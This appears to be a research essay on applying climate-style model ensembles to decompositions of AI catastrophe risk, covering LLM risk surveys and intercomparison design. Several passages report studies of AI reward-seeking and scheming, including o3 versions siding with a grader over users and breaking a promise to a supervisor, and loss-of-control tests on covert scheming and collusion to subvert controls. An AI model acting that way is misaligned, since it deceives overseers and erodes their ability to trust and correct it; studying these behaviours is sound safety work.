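Averaging several models works well only under certain conditions. Climate models and geopolitical forecasts meet most of them. Decompositions of AI risk meet fewer, although some of the gaps look fixable:

| Condition | Climate models | Geopolitical forecasts | Decompositions of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quantity | Yes, because organisers fix the experiments | Yes, because each question has a rule for settling it | Rarely, but organisers could fix the endpoint |
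| Some skill | Good for global temperature, weaker for regional rain | Small for most experts, larger for selected forecasters | Unknown |
| Partly independent errors | Somewhat: 24 models behaved like three or four | Somewhat: people know different things but read the same news | Doubtful |
| Checkable output | Past climate and single processes | Nearly everything, often within a year | Individual steps at most |
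| Enough members | More than 84 models | Thousands of people | A handful |

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model AI risk, mainly from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They report an emerging consensus that the field will need several models rather than one, and they recommend an ensemble approach. One of their precedents is Bayesian model averaging, which climate scientists and epidemiologists use to weight models by how well they predict. This weighting is hard to apply to AI risk because no model of AI catastrophe has a record of predicting catastrophes.

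### Do the estimates concern the same quantity?

The conditions for a useful ensemble mostly don't hold in alignment at present. Carlsmith's six steps cover the period up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years. The division between outer and inner alignment has no probability attached to it.

The best reply is that organisers can have every team estimate the same outcome, as climate scientists do. They could ask for the probability of extinction, permanent collapse or permanent loss of human control by 2070, without specifying how it would happen. If they asked about a sudden takeover instead, the question would exclude Kasirzadeh's gradual collapse.

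A problem decomposition can still yield predictions. Someone who thinks inner alignment is the hard part should expect systems trained on a good objective to pursue something else when circumstances change. They can predict how often this will happen in a particular test, and so can someone who thinks the hard part is choosing the objective.

Where the outputs still don't share a scale, teams can compare rankings. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models might disagree greatly about the damage AI will do each year but agree that safeguard A helps more than B, and B more than C. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* combines such rankings in epidemiology by treating each disease model as a voter that ranks the possible interventions. In two outbreak examples, every voting rule chose the same interventions as a ranking based on the models'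 average projections. Adding noisy models made little difference, but adding biased ones made the rankings less reliable, so voting doesn't remove shared error either.

### Does each decomposition have some skill?

Climate models and the best political forecasters have track records, but estimates of AI catastrophe have none.

The problem is worse for misaligned AI than for misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical records to estimate how often a harm would occur without language models, then estimates how much the models add. Historical records can supply that baseline for cyberattacks but not for loss of control over AI, which can't happen without AI.

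Jackson and colleagues also point out that most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling these connections is hard work, since five parameters have ten pairs and ten have forty-five. But if the steps to a disaster tend to succeed together, ignoring the connections makes the total too low.

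Workshop participants suspected that many current methods amount to lower bounds for another reason: they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. If most of the decompositions in an ensemble have this fault, their average will be too low. Adding one like Soares's, which probably overestimates the risk, would improve the ensemble more than adding another list of steps to disaster.

Averaging these decompositions can be better than picking one at random even if they have little skill. But this isn't a reason to prefer the average to a direct guess by someone who has read all of them.

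### How independent are the errors?

Many of the people who estimate AI risk know one another and have read the same texts. Most of the usable models Bates found were reviews of Carlsmith's, and many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had links to effective altruism. This makes them more likely to have overlooked the same things, though it doesn't mean their estimates are wrong.

Language models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question was taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model also had to give a range, a main cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran each model five times at every reasoning setting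 it offers, for a total of 3,330 queries, all started on 6 November 2026.

The models largely agreed with one another, while the researchers who had answered the same question did not:

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

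If the models' errors were independent and centred on the truth, these answers would put the risk at 10.2%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. But the models have too much in common for that estimate to be believable. There are more than seven models per developer on average, many presumably versions of one another, and models from different developers learn from much of the same text. That text may well include this survey and its results, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned things like surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers train their models to behave.

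Two other results fit this explanation. Estimates from newer models varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for models released since March 2026 and 5.5 for older ones, but they weren't higher. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, although it raised the top of its range.

But the more expensive models gave higher estimates, with the typical figure rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. More expensive models are usually more capable, so their estimates may be better informed. Kauk suggests testing this by withholding published estimates from a model's training data and seeing whether it still gives a similar figure. Until someone runs that test, agreement among 241 models is only slightly better evidence than one model's answer.

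The human answers are more encouraging. People who answered the same question disagreed five times as much as the models did, so they can't all have been repeating one figure. The question has no deadline, though, so some of them may have been imagining different periods. People who disagree widely about the numbers can also all leave out the same danger.

Climate models also share errors, and scientists still find their average useful. But climate scientists can estimate how much the errors overlap by comparing the models' results with observations. For AI risk, researchers can only look at what each author has read and which steps the decompositions share.

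### What can anyone check before a catastrophe?

The strongest objection to treating AI risk like climate is that nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe until it is too late. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model can't be shown to be valid without testing it against outcomes, but its purpose is to help people avoid those outcomes.

Nobody can yet score a projection of the climate in 2100 either, but a climate model deserves less trust if it fails tests on past warming or individual processes.

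Some parts of an AI risk model allow similar tests. A model of cyberattacks might include an estimate of how much an AI system helps a novice hacker. Researchers can check that estimate by setting novices a challenge and measuring how much better they do with access to the system. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and consider it underexplored. They also suggest checking whether a model's output depends heavily on doubtful inputs, and whether the ranking of inputs by importance stays consistent. A model can pass both of these checks even if it doesn't describe the real world.

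Researchers are starting to test predictions about misbehaving AI as well. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses 400 cases in contained computer environments to check whether its framework can predict failures. The cases cover four kinds of risk, including covert scheming and AI systems that work together to subvert controls. This format is promising because a rival framework could make predictions about the same cases. However, the cases consist of 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, so they provide far fewer than 400 independent pieces of evidence.

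### An experiment on which decompositions could differ

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by scoring its output and strengthening whatever led to high scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of motivation that could lead to the highest possible scores. The AI might care about reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It might have some other long-term goal and seek high scores only to gain influence, which would make it a schemer. Or it might have a patchwork of motivations that each lead to high scores in particular situations.

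All three can look the same during training but suggest different dangers afterwards. A schemer would probably seek power, while an AI that cares about reward might be easier to control as long as somebody is still grading it. A risk decomposition based on the assumption that the AI is a schemer should therefore include a higher probability that people fail to stop it. The AI researcher Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes an AI's habits of thought, and that the AI doesn't in general end up pursuing reward.

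An AI that tries to please its grader is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intended, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what the AI believed about the grader.

They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents said the opposite. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

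grader gap = rate of double marks when the grader prefers them − rate of double marks when users prefer them

If the first copy used double marks 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences instead would have a negative gap. The documents have to describe the grader and somebody else as having opposite preferences, because a model that learned only that the grader likes double marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to please users.

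Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other.

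The result also held for breaking a promise, which is more serious than punctuation. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. This time, the documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one preferred honesty and the other a finished task. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points between the two versions.

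The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also checks the method on models whose motives the researchers already knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think that model's training hadn't worked very well.

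An ensemble of decompositions could have predicted this sort of result. Somebody who expects training to produce reward-seekers should have predicted a growing gap, and so should somebody who expects schemers, because a schemer tries to please the grader for its own reasons. Somebody who expects a patchwork of coding habits might have predicted little change, since a habit shouldn't depend on what the grader likes. So the result counts somewhat against the patchwork, but it leaves open the more worrying question of whether the model is a reward-seeker or a schemer. Turner could accept this result too, since the experiment doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake.

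Predictions like these could provide the weights that decompositions of AI risk lack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one decomposition implies a 30% risk of catastrophe and an 80% chance that the gap will grow, while another implies 5% and 40%. If they start with equal weights and the gap does grow, the first should then get two thirds of the weight, which raises the weighted average risk from 17.5% to about 21.7%.

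Relying heavily on that calculation would be a mistake. The experiment concerns what training does to an AI's motives, and has no bearing on whether governments or companies could stop a dangerous system. A team that is right about motives could still be very wrong about that, so the result should mainly affect the step about motives.

The result is also uncertain because it comes from one training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks, and the increase was small or mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks. A null result would have been even harder to interpret, because the invented documents might not have changed the model's beliefs. All three predictions also start from the premise that AI systems acquire motivations that lead to high scores in training. If that premise is badly wrong, three decompositions built on those predictions would all be wrong together.

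### Are there enough decompositions?

Only a handful of well-developed decompositions exist, but this is probably the least serious problem, because members with related errors add little after the first few. Researchers who model the economics of climate policy have held useful comparisons with very few members. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* (Fujimori, Krey and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 global exercises since 1993, with between 3 and 19 models each.

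Experts who understand both AI and a particular danger are scarce, so Jackson and colleagues discuss using language models as simulated experts. They warn that this is circular, because the systems making the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. Kauk's results also suggest that, in practice, hundreds of simulated experts may supply little more than one opinion, so three teams that break the problem up differently would be more useful.

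### What would an intercomparison for AI risk need?

Nobody appears to have run an ensemble of AI risk decompositions. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compares AI models of the weather and climate, not models of AI risk. The MTAIR model contains only one detailed decomposition. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes a small workshop that came closer. Each participant wrote a five-stage scenario of events leading to superintelligence, then discussed and revised it in a group of three. They asked one another how soon they would expect superintelligence if the early stages of somebody else's scenario came true. This helps separate disagreement about whether those stages will happen from disagreement about what would follow them.

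The climate policy models that Fujimori and colleagues study are a better template than models of the atmosphere because, like decompositions of AI risk, they have to represent governments, companies and new technology. Fujimori and colleagues propose that a central body approve each comparison and that the organisers publish the rules for comment before anyone runs a model. For AI risk, people would use this comment period to argue over the endpoint and the deadline. Organisers would also need a few shared scenarios, such as fast and slow AI progress, each with strict and weak regulation. They could build on the work of CFG, a European think tank that has drawn on the IPCC's socio-economic pathways to write scenarios for AI.

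Next, the organisers would have to recruit teams that decompose the risk in different ways. They might invite one that lists steps to catastrophe, one that lists requirements for safety, one that models gradual collapse and one that starts from the technical problem of alignment. Fujimori and colleagues note that projects funded by the European Union have dominated recent comparisons of climate policy models, which could bias the scenarios that reach the IPCC. If one foundation paid for every AI risk team, people could reasonably worry about the same kind of bias. Each team should also register its steps and main sources so that others can see which decompositions are near-copies.

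Organisers would then have to separate the effect of a decomposition from the effect of the person using it. Suppose three people each fill in the same three decompositions. If each person gets similar answers from all three, the decompositions matter little and any disagreement between the people is about AI itself. If the three people agree on each decomposition's answer but the answers differ between decompositions, the structure matters a great deal. Organisers should vary the order in which people fill in the decompositions, since people may remember their first answer and try to match it.

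Every team would also predict the results of experiments that nobody has run, and the organisers would keep the predictions sealed until the results came in. The o3 results are already public, so they are no longer a fair test. But teams could predict how the grader gap will change during another company's training run, or whether safety training will shrink it. Højmark and colleagues have already predicted that reward-seeking will grow in future models, so there is at least one forecast to score.

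Before anyone compares the results, the organisers need to check them for errors. Fujimori and colleagues describe checks that the numbers match historical records, that near-term changes are feasible and that subtotals add up. For AI risk, checking the totals would catch anyone whose probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. The organisers could also test whether their reviewers notice errors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and then sending all twelve to an expert to assess.

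A second round is worthwhile. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, teams of disease modellers submitted results, discussed them and submitted again. The discussion cleared up several misunderstandings about what the interventions and objectives meant. The organisers kept the results anonymous so that nobody would defer to a famous team or drift towards the group's view. Anonymity seems even more important in a small community where a few people's estimates are well known.

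Finally, somebody would have to publish and explain the results. Workshop participants liked the idea of a body similar to the IPCC, but pointed out that governments put pressure on the IPCC and that AI companies would have strong reasons to want low risk estimates. They also thought that the public should see the main findings, but that only trusted technical bodies should see the details of possible attacks. Restricting those details is sensible for bioweapons, but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

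An exercise on the scale of CMIP would also be too slow. Its latest round took more than three years to go from planning the scenarios to the first results, while the AI Futures Project overhauled its forecasts in less than three months. The workshop participants generally wanted new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, to trigger updates. Epidemiologists have shown that many teams can work at closer to this speed. According to *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has released nearly 1.8 million projections. But those teams already had working models of how diseases spread and could compare them with new cases every week.
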